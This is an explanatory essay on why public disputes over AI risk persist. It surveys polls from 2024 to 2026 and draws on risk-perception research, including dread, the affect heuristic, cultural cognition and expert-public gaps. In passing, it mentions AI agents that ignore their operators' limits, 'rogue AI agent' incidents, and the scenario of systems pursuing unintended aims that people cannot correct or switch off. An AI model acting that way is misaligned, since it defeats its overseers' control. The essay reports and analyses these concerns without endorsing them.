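# Why public disputes over AI risk persist, and whether evidence can settle them

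## What is in dispute when people argue about AI risk?

"AI risk" refers to the harms that artificial intelligence does, or might do, to people. These harms have little in common beyond the technology, so two people arguing about AI risk may have different ones in mind.

The gravest risk in dispute is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In the usual account, engineers build systems that outperform people at most tasks, the systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Another risk is misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as a criminal breaking into a bank's computers or a government flooding an election with invented news. Many people are thinking instead of whether AI will take their jobs or push down their wages. Others worry about human relationships, including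 children who confide in chatbots, and about adults who let a machine do their thinking. Some harms are already here. Hiring software can discriminate, and police forces can track faces in a crowd. People who campaign on these harms sometimes complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from them.

Americans do not fear all of these equally. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults to rate a list of possible consequences of AI. According to ABC's account, carried in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, and 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. The hacking item does not specify whether a person gave the order, so it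 could count as misuse or as loss of control. In a Fox News poll reported in Balara (2026), *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. Half of US adults expect AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, according to a Pew Research Center finding cited in Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant*.

Risk researchers distinguish a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A program that can find security holes in other software is a hazard, but how large a risk it poses depends on who can use it, how fast the software's owners repair the holes, and what an intruder could reach through them. Two people can therefore agree on everything the program can do and still disagree widely about the risk. The simplest calculation multiplies probability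 by severity, and the severity of extinction is so large that the result depends almost entirely on the probability. In a world of eight billion people, a 10% chance of extinction comes to 800 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 100,000 comes to 80,000. Nobody can estimate the probability from past cases, because there are none.

### Opinion in late 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data on 16 November, compares five recent American surveys that picked respondents at random. It leaves out the many online polls that anyone can join. In all five surveys, more people took a negative view of AI than a positive one. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both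 equally. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, was released on 30 September after a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat concerned). Even more, 86%, would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% were against it.

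The unease reaches beyond the United States. In mid-September the British firm Public First, working for the news outlet Politico, interviewed just over 2,000 adults online in each of six countries: Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Canada and the United States. In France 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, including 12.2% who thought it nearly certain, while 6.3% ruled out any danger, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. Across the six countries, the share that saw at least a moderate risk ran from 55% to 65%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). But all six are rich Western countries. When Pew put its concerned-or-excited question to 25 countries in spring 2025, the median country had 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited, IT-Online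 reported. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, a level that only Italians matched. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) puts South Korea lowest, at 16%.

These figures may depend partly on how the questions are asked. Pew and Gallup both offer a middle answer, and only 9% chose the positive answer in each survey. Ipsos and Quinnipiac offered only two answers. In the Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse. The positive share ranges from 9% to 42% across the four polls, while the negative share stays between 52% and 57% in three of them. Most people who choose the middle answer seem to lean positive when they have to pick a side. But Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Ipsos asks whether it is good or bad for society,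 so this remains a guess until someone asks each half of one sample a different version of the same question.

Answers also depend on whom the question is about. In the same Ipsos poll, 49% said AI was bad for them personally, eight points fewer than said it was bad for society. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a wider gap in October 2025: 48.6% of US adults thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% thought so for the average American. Some changes of wording make no difference. GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* notes that in 2018 Americans were just as likely to agree that the technology needs careful management whether the question named AI, robots or both.

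Questions about extinction are the most sensitive. Besides the polls above, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), written for the magazine The Argument, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer. For *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, YouGov gave people a list of things that might end humanity and asked them to pick the three most likely.

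| What pollsters asked | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Irtafax) | Adults in six Western countries, September 2026 | 55–65% |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH) | US adults, October 2026 | 33% |
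| Extinction because of AI is likely (Jain) | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI or robots among the three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov) | Adults in several Western countries | 9–16% |

The 73% and the 33% come from the same country within a few weeks of each other, though the different samples and dates make the comparison imperfect. The simplest explanation is that the questions set different thresholds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be somewhat concerned about it without calling the risk high. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is true if "a risk" means any chance worth worrying about, but not if it means a probable outcome. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools poll questions from many countries, found a similar split, with 54% agreement on items about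 concern over extinction and 28.2% on items about how people perceive the risk of it. Quoting only one of these numbers can make the public seem much more worried, or much less, than the numbers together suggest.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Much of the public is also uneasy about AI. People still disagree about how serious the danger is, which danger should take priority, what to do and whom to believe, and these disputes involve different parties.

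Citizens disagree about AI's risks, and in the United States they divide partly along party lines. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Pew found a much smaller gap on general concern, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans concerned. In Britain, views vary little by party but a great deal by how much people use AI. Daily users are the only group with a more favourable than unfavourable view of AI companies, while 76% of non-users dislike them, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. These figures don't show whether using AI makes people like the companies or disliking the companies keeps people away from AI.

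The public also disagrees with experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, describes wide gaps between their views on employment, the economy and healthcare. Experts disagree with one another too. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Other specialists think the chance is a tiny fraction of that.

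Americans lean towards seeing misuse of AI as a greater danger than AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children were the most mobilising, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. But people are not always moved to act by the danger they think most serious. A quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought it likely that AI would end humanity, yet did not name AI as one of their top two issues. They may not have fully meant the first answer, or they may have thought that voting could do nothing about the danger.

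People who agree on standards for AI still disagree about how much to slow its development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published by the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, reports that 64% of US adults hold that view and 8% think AI is developing too slowly. Majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, but the parties differ on how much it should prioritise limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. When Quinnipiac offered four policies on pace, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose only slowing it. In Britain, LBC's poll found 37% in favour of a pause until stronger safeguards exist and 18% in favour of stopping altogether. The French split almost evenly over whether their country should accept falling behind for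 the sake of safer AI, with 42.6% in favour and 40.2% against.

People also disagree about whom to believe. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 39% told AP-NORC that neither party can do a good job on AI. Such distrust can lead people to doubt either the companies' assurances or their warnings. In the Public First poll, about half of French respondents thought that laboratory staff who warn of extinction are sincere, and a quarter thought the warnings were marketing. Clubic also reports that the French developer Mistral accused its American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition, and that President Trump called the extinction risk a hoax.

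### What an argument can rest on

Evidence bears on some of these disputes more than others, so it helps to sort the premises, the claims an argument rests on, into five types.

- A current fact is a claim about how things are now: that a certain hiring program rejects women more often than equally qualified men. An auditor can check it this month by sending in matched applications.
- A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is one.
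- A causal claim says what brings about what. When 56% of voters in the Fox News poll said that AI hurts job creation in the United States, they made a claim of this type. To test it one has to know how many jobs employers would have created without AI.
- A definition fixes what a word covers. If an AI agent ignores its operator's limits for one afternoon, some people will call that loss of control, and others will keep the phrase for a system that nobody can ever switch off.
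- A value says what matters and how much. In an earlier poll, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read medical scans, and 81% wanted AI and a human together. Most wanted a human involved even if the AI had proved more accurate.

The last example also shows how hard it can be to tell disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. One respondent may believe that a person should take part in such decisions whatever the error rate, while another may doubt that the proof of accuracy would be sound.

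Real arguments combine several types of dispute. For example, people who want to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can show that they are safe need a forecast that disaster is likely enough without a halt. They also need a causal claim that a halt would reduce the danger and not just move the work to another country. Finally, they need a definition of "safe" and a judgement that the halt is worth delaying medicines and other benefits. A new test result is direct evidence about current systems but bears only loosely on these four points. Time will settle some forecasts, but nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction.

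### Two explanations

One explanation for why people keep disagreeing after new evidence arrives is that some of the worries they voice are proxy concerns. A proxy concern is a worry that someone voices about one thing, such as a technology's safety, but that is driven wholly or partly by another, such as who controls the technology. A woman may say that AI is unsafe because she objects to a handful of firms owning it, and she need not be lying, or even aware of this motive. Dismissals can work the same way. An investor with money in AI has a financial reason to believe the danger is overblown, however large it is. If this explanation is right, a report that a model has passed its safety tests does not address the concern driving the dispute.

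The rival explanation is that people disagree about the danger itself, as they say they do. How dangerous AI is depends on forecasts and causal claims that nobody can yet check, so careful people will judge them differently. This explanation is appealing for disputes among experts, who know the test results as well as anyone and still give very different estimates of the risk.

If the dispute over AI risk stands in for something else, people's views of AI's safety should follow their views of AI companies more closely than their knowledge of safety tests, and opponents should stay opposed even when asked to assume that AI is safe. If the dispute rests on open questions, opinions should converge where forecasts come due and stay divided on remote ones. Both explanations could be true of the same public, or of the same person, and some evidence fits either. The 74% who have little or no trust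 in AI company leaders may be expressing a grievance about corporate power. But people who cannot check a forecast have to rely on whoever made it, so distrust of the forecaster is also a good reason to doubt the forecast.

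## Why do people judge the same danger differently?

In the 1970s, engineers who counted the yearly deaths from different technologies were baffled by the public's fear of nuclear power. By their figures, reactors killed far fewer people than cars did, yet people marched against reactors. Many engineers blamed ignorance, but psychologists and anthropologists doubted that explanation. Psychologists looked for the qualities that make a hazard seem worse than its death toll, while anthropologists asked what a group gains by fearing one danger and overlooking another.

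The difference between these explanations helps identify proxy concerns. Someone who fears reactors because a single accident could empty a whole region is worried about the reactors themselves, but someone who fears them because she dislikes the centralised, secretive society she thinks they require is at least partly voicing a proxy concern. Researchers have applied both explanations to AI.

### Dread and the unknown

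The psychologists' approach, known as the psychometric paradigm, explains perceived risk by how lay people rate a hazard's qualities, such as dread and unfamiliarity. It began with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), a response to the engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr had used accident statistics to work out how much risk society tolerates, and concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them. Fischhoff's team thought it better to ask people about their preferences than to infer them from the risks they put up with.

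The researchers recruited 76 people in Oregon, all members of a civic organisation called the League of Women Voters or their spouses, and gave them a list of thirty activities and technologies that included smoking, handguns, bicycles and nuclear power. Participants rated the risk or the benefit of each by giving 10 to the lowest item and scaling the others from there, so an item with twice the risk got 20. They also rated each item on nine qualities, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

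Many of these qualities overlap. Hazards that people call new, for instance, also tend to be ones they think science understands poorly. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scales behind many correlated ones, reduced the nine qualities to two factors. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) described a larger version with 81 hazards and 18 qualities, in which the same two factors stood out. "Dread" combines a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, deadly consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. "Unknown" combines newness, invisibility, delayed harm and poor scientific understanding. Nuclear weapons and nuclear reactors scored extremely high on dread, and genetic technology scored high on the unknown. Dread mattered more. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more risk they saw in it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate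 it.

Slovic also compared how League members, students, members of a business club, and fifteen professional risk assessors ranked the thirty hazards. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the club members ranked it eighth and the assessors twentieth. The assessors ranked X-rays seventh, but League members ranked them twenty-second. The assessors' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year.

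When asked how many deaths to expect in an average year, League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of anything on the list, so their disagreement with the assessors was not simply a mistake about the number of deaths. They expected few deaths in an ordinary year but an enormous number in a disastrous one, and that possibility weighed heavily in what they called risk. Part of the disagreement was therefore over the definition of "risk", which meant expected deaths to the assessors but also covered control, fairness and the worst case for lay people. There were only fifteen assessors, though, and few of them specialized in reactors.

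### Judging by a general feeling

The riskier people think a technology is, the less benefit they see in it. In reality, dangerous technologies tend to be useful, because people seldom keep one that is both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, found that the inverse link in people's judgments depended on how good or bad they felt about the technology overall. Slovic and his colleagues later used the term "affect heuristic" for this habit of judging risks and benefits from a general good or bad feeling. Someone who dislikes pesticides, for example, will rate them as dangerous and also doubt that they do much for harvests.

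*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes two experiments testing whether people's overall feeling about a hazard guides their judgements of both its risk and its benefit. In one, people answered under time pressure, which leaves less room for weighing risk and benefit separately, and the inverse link between the two judgements grew stronger. In the other, people received information about only one side, for example that nuclear power has large benefits. Their judgements of the other side tended to shift too, so that people who had read about benefits saw less risk, although they had learned nothing about safety.

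If people judge AI's risks by how they feel about it, a chatbot that helps someone with a tax return may make her less afraid of humans losing control of AI, although the two have little to do with each other. But an inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit does not alone prove that people are relying on feeling. Someone who distrusts a company has good reason to doubt both its safety claims and its promises, so she would rate the risk higher and the benefit lower.

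### An objection about averages

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric paradigm looked more successful than it was. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he pointed out that its researchers usually averaged people's ratings of each hazard before analysing them. Dread and the paradigm's other factors explain most of the variation in those averages, but only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings.

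An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose hazards differ from each other in their ratings with a variance of 1, and people disagree about the same hazard with a variance of 4. A quality that perfectly captures the differences between hazards then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging each hazard's ratings over 100 people reduces the variance from disagreement from 4 to 0.04. The same quality now explains 1/(1 + 0.04), or 96%, of the variance in the averages, even though people disagree as much as before.

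The objection is serious here because dread may explain why people in general rate reactors as riskier than bicycles without explaining why one person fears reactors and her neighbour does not. Sjöberg also argued that dread is hardly an independent cause, since saying you dread something is nearly the same as saying you think it is dangerous. He found that predictions improved when people were also asked whether a technology tampers with nature, which is closer to a moral objection than to an estimate of harm.

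### How Germans rated AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) at RWTH Aachen University applied the rating method to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from promoting innovation to destroying humanity, and recruited 1,100 people from an online panel, chosen to resemble the German population. Each person rated fifteen randomly chosen statements on how likely they were, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative it would be if they came true. The team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

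Across all the statements, the average was +34.7 for perceived risk, −5.2 for usefulness and −19.7 for the overall verdict. People saw the greatest risk in criminals misusing AI (+68.4), AI supervising their private lives (+67.1) and AI determining warfare (+66.4). AI destroying humanity scored only +42.3, below AI writing the news on its own (+50.3). People may have given extinction a lower risk score because they thought it unlikely. But they also judged it less harshly than misuse by criminals (−43.4 against −66.1) in the overall verdict, which asked them to assume that each development had come true. It is hard to believe that anyone would hold that view on reflection. Half of the respondents finished the whole questionnaire in less than ten minutes, and the team acknowledge that the method captures quick reactions, not careful assessments. One would expect people answering this way to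 rely on the affect heuristic. Some people also tick boxes carelessly in these conditions, which pulls every average towards the middle of the scale.

Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and perceived benefit explained 96.5% of the variation in the overall verdict, while the perceived likelihood of a development was unrelated to it. Sjöberg's objection applies here, because these are averages over a couple of hundred people per statement. Age, gender and attitudes to technology explained only about 6% of the variation in individuals' perceived risk and 10% in their perceived benefit. Older people saw somewhat more risk, and people who felt able to handle AI saw somewhat less. Brauner and colleagues also didn't measure the qualities that the psychometric paradigm used to explain risk judgements, such as dread, control and novelty, so their study shows how risky Germans think AI is but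 not where it belongs on Slovic's map.

### Experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the same 1,100 Germans with 119 academic AI researchers. They recruited the researchers, most of whom worked in Germany, through their own contacts and lists of recent authors. On average, the researchers thought the developments were more likely than the public did (25 versus 13), less risky (19 versus 35) and more useful (15 versus −5). This resembles the old gap between experts and the public over nuclear power, though the pattern was less uniform across individual statements.

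| "In ten years, AI ..." | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| independently drives automobiles | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

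Each person rated only fifteen statements, so each expert figure rests on about 25 people and small differences mean little. Some of the gaps are too large to be chance. The experts and the public largely agreed about what will happen with driverless cars but disagreed about whether it is dangerous, as lay people and risk assessors did over reactors. On extinction, they differed mostly about whether it will happen, which fits the rival explanation that people disagree about the danger itself. The experts saw more risk than the public did in surveillance and social division. On jobs, the two groups agreed about the risk, but the experts' overall verdict was close to neutral (+3) and the public's was clearly negative (−34), perhaps because they differ about values or about who would bear the loss.

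The public and the experts also weighed risk and benefit differently. Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how far the overall verdict moves when one rating changes and the other stays fixed. For the public, the coefficients were −0.361 for risk and +0.703 for benefit, so perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk. For the experts, they were −0.195 and +0.623, so benefit counted about three times as much. The public gave risk nearly twice the weight that the experts did.

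The public's judgements of risk and benefit had a much stronger negative correlation (−0.64) than the experts' (−0.30). This would be expected if experts judge risk and benefit separately while lay people let one feeling decide both. But the team did not change anyone's feelings about AI, as Finucane's team did with nuclear power, so they cannot show that feeling caused the difference.

Giving risk more weight does not by itself make people pessimists. In a smaller study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 52 people in Germany and 60 in China responded to the 71 statements. The Chinese participants were more optimistic even though they gave risk more weight (−0.463, against −0.337 in Germany) and benefit less (+0.484, against +0.715), so indifference to risk does not explain their optimism. The researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach, so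 the result is weak evidence about either country as a whole, although the German coefficients are close to those in the large German sample.

### What worries AI researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Unlike ratings of a fixed list, the answers can show which danger comes to mind first. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey and about 5.3% completed it. The analysis used 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. The team sorted the answers into categories by hand, placing some in more than one.

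Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. Based on these figures, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that extinction gets too much attention in the media and in policy, and conclude that most researchers see AI as a more normal technology than the public debate suggests.

The 3.4% figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Neighbouring categories hold similar worries, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), so a different coding scheme could have produced a figure of up to about 10%. A person's greatest worry also doesn't show how likely she thinks each danger is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The survey also predates the rogue-agent incidents of 2026. Researchers'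 worries did vary with their forecasts, however. Half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of what people can, is inevitable, and about 5% of that half named existential risk or alignment. Of those who did not agree, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype.

The researchers and the public differed widely on overall benefit but little on harms. Of the researchers, 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Asked to choose from the same list of possible harms, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Together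 with the weak inverse link among the German experts, this suggests that people who know the technology can think it both dangerous and useful, while lay people more often see it as one or the other.

### Fear as a sign of belonging

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the world holds more dangers than anyone can attend to, so every society has to choose among them, and that people choose the dangers that justify the way they want to live together. A group that distrusts big business and prizes equality will be quick to notice industrial pollution, because it is a reason to restrain big business. Those who prize individual enterprise will find the same pollution tolerable, because alarm about it would invite the government to interfere.

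Their followers organized this cultural theory along two dimensions. "Group" is how strongly a community binds its members, and "grid" is how far rank and rules dictate what each person may do. The combinations give four ways of life: hierarchical (strong group, strong grid), egalitarian (strong group, weak grid), individualist (weak on both) and fatalist (weak group, strong grid). From the 1990s, researchers measured these outlooks with questionnaires and compared them with people's fears.

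Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, built on this work with collaborators including Slovic. They use "cultural cognition" to mean the tendency to accept or reject claims about risk according to the values of one's social group. They measured values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and one from individualist to communitarian. They reason that an ordinary person's beliefs about climate change have no effect on the climate but may greatly affect how her friends and colleagues treat her. She therefore has more to gain from fitting in than from being right, and will, without noticing, find the arguments for her group's position more convincing.

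In 2009 Kahan, Braman and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, which few Americans knew anything about. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* challenged the idea that people would warm to the technology as they learned more. Half of the roughly 1,850 American participants read only a sentence or two saying what nanotechnology is, and the other half also read balanced paragraphs about its possible benefits and risks. Among those who read only the short description, about six in ten thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, both among people with hierarchical and individualist values and among people with egalitarian and communitarian values. Among those who also read the balanced text, 86% of the hierarchical individualists thought so, compared with 23% of the egalitarian communitarians.

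In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk climate change poses, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their skill with numbers. The best informed were very slightly less worried than the rest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused public doubt. This was because the effect of knowledge depended on values. Egalitarian communitarians with more knowledge and skill were more concerned, while hierarchical individualists with more knowledge and skill were less concerned, so the gap between the two groups was widest among their most knowledgeable members. Kahan's explanation is that able people are better at finding reasons for what their group already thinks.

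The nanotechnology study was an experiment, so the information itself caused the groups to diverge. The climate study was a survey, so it cannot rule out that something else about well-informed conservatives and liberals, such as the news they follow, shapes both their knowledge and their views. Other researchers explain such divergence without invoking loyalty, as the result of reasonable people starting from different beliefs.

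### How much do worldviews explain?

Critics of cultural theory have mostly objected that people's outlooks have only small effects on how they judge risk. In *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) gave 129 residents of Norwich in England a questionnaire that covered both cultural theory and the psychometric paradigm. The qualities of the hazards explained far more of the variation in perceived risk than people's outlooks did. Outlook correlated very weakly with fear, and only 32% of the residents fitted clearly into one of the four ways of life. The rest agreed with several or with none. Sjöberg, who had strongly criticised the psychometric paradigm, criticised cultural theory even more strongly and estimated its share of the explained variation at a tenth or less.

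The psychologist Sander van der Linden (2016), in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis*, also criticized the thesis as circular. The questions that measure Kahan's worldviews ask about matters such as equality and the role of government, so they come close to measuring political ideology. Using the answers to predict opinions on a politically divisive subject is therefore close to using people's politics to predict their politics. He also thought the approach gave too little weight to influences that work across worldviews, such as learning what most scientists think.

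There is also a case for cultural theory. Marris and her colleagues noted that the comparison favours the psychometric paradigm, because a question about dread refers directly to the hazard and a question about equality is only distantly related to it. They also found that the correlations, though small, fell in the pattern they expected from cultural theory, with people of different outlooks fearing different things. And outlook could have a weak average effect across many hazards but a strong effect on the few that have come to signal group membership. Climate change was one of those in the United States by 2012, and the question is whether AI has become another.

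### Do worldviews shape opinion on AI?

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for types of people in an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 US adults. They used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers without defining the groups in advance. They based the groups on nine questions about AI, with six on specific worries, such as bias, impersonation and job loss, and one each on excitement, trust and regulation.

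Respondents fell into four groups. Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%) were mostly "very concerned" about each danger, while the Extreme Alarm group (29.1%) was "extremely concerned" about nearly all of them. Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) were "somewhat concerned", and the AI Ambivalent group (10.6%) gave mixed answers and trusted AI the most.

The same survey also asked about road safety, and the Extreme Alarm group saw speeding, drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and three other driving problems as more serious than any other group did. Rafe and colleagues treat this as evidence for cultural theory, because worry about one hazard carried over to another, as it would if a worldview lay behind both.

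That conclusion goes too far. The survey didn't ask about the worldviews that Douglas, Wildavsky and Kahan described. The differences were also small: on a three-point scale, the Extreme Alarm and AI Ambivalent groups were between 0.16 and 0.26 points apart on each driving problem. Above all, Douglas and Wildavsky said that people select their dangers, so an egalitarian should fear corporate technology and worry less about disorder, while a hierarchist should do the reverse. Greater worry about both biased algorithms and drivers who smoke marijuana is closer to what Sjöberg called general risk sensitivity, a tendency to worry more about everything. The pattern may even reflect how people answer surveys, since some choose the strongest option on any scale.

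A general tendency to worry does not explain one result. When asked whether AI or humans would drive better, the Moderate Skeptics favoured humans more than any other group did, even the Extreme Alarm group. The paper attributes this to distrust of AI. But it also reports that 46% of the Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% and 79% of the two more worried groups, the Concerned Pragmatists and the Extreme Alarm group. The reason therefore remains unclear.

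A much larger study, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), looked at values directly using the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, family, authority, trust and politics. It is an October preprint that no journal has reviewed yet. Its data cover 40,960 people in 24 countries, with interviews that began in 2024 and 2025. Of those who gave a view on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% said good.

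One study sorted people into eleven profiles based on their values, leaving out every question on AI, and then compared the profiles' opinions of AI. Secular people with liberal views on private life and little confidence in institutions were the most favourable, at 62.2%, and religious people with strict views on the family were the least favourable, at 49.1%. But three other religious profiles were above 60%, and the most secular and cosmopolitan profile was at only 54.1%. Altogether, a person's profile accounted for 0.70% of the variation in opinions of AI.

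This number understates the importance of values because the question had only two answers. Suppose that half the people in a survey had the most favourable profile and half had the least favourable. A pollster would report a gap of 13 percentage points between them as a major finding, but it would account for less than 2% of the variation in answers, because nearly all the variation would be among people with the same profile. The same arithmetic applies to some of the complaints about cultural theory. Even so, the gap would be much wider on a subject that had become a marker of identity. In the nanotechnology experiment, the gap was 63 points after people had read the balanced text.

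In the pooled data, the best predictor of a favourable view of AI was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better or worse. This question also ranked among the ten strongest predictors for every country in at least one version of the analysis. A typical increase in optimism about science went with a rise of 16.6 points in the chance of a favourable view in one profile and 4.7 points in another. This looks like an indirect form of the affect heuristic, in which people judge AI by how they feel about technology in general. The pattern does not hold everywhere. A group of four countries with mostly religious and traditional values (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the lowest optimism about science but the most favourable view of AI, at 65.7%.

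The study leaves the question about American groups open because Flanders and Nungsari did not use Kahan's scales and left party preferences out of the analysis. "Good or bad for humanity" is also a broader judgement than a rating of risk.

### Party lines in the United States

Kahan's account gives a reason to expect party divisions on AI to grow. Opinions on nanotechnology did not divide along party lines until people received information that each side could interpret in its own way, and something similar may have happened with AI.

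In 2024 there was little sign of a political divide over AI risk. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict which of their four groups a person belonged to from party, ideology, age, gender, income, race and a few other traits. Their model scored only 0.025 on a standard measure of fit, where 0 means the traits don't help at all. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be in the Extreme Alarm group rather than the Concerned Pragmatists, with odds 1.2 times as high, but each step from liberal towards conservative on a five-point scale lowered those odds by 10%. Together, these effects meant that a very conservative Republican had odds about a fifth lower than a very liberal Democrat. Gender mattered more than party or ideology, and men were about twice as likely as women to be in the AI Ambivalent group. When Rafe and colleagues analysed Republicans and Democrats separately, they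 found nearly the same four groups in each party.

By September 2026 the parties had moved apart on at least one question. In YouGov's poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. The direction of the gap is consistent with Republicans following President Trump, who had dismissed the extinction risk. Yet on Pew's question about general concern, the gap was only seven points. The wording may explain part of the difference, because "very serious" picks out the most worried people, and the parties could differ there while agreeing that AI is a worry. Views also vary far more within each party than between the party averages.

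These polls all predate the November 2026 midterm elections, so they cannot show whether the campaign pulled the parties further apart. The best test would be to ask the same people the September question again, along with Kahan's worldview questions. If worry fell among Republicans who had followed the campaign closely but held steady among those who had not, that would suggest party cues caused the change. A similar change in both groups would suggest another cause, such as the news about AI itself.

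## What did earlier disputes over technology and health stand in for?

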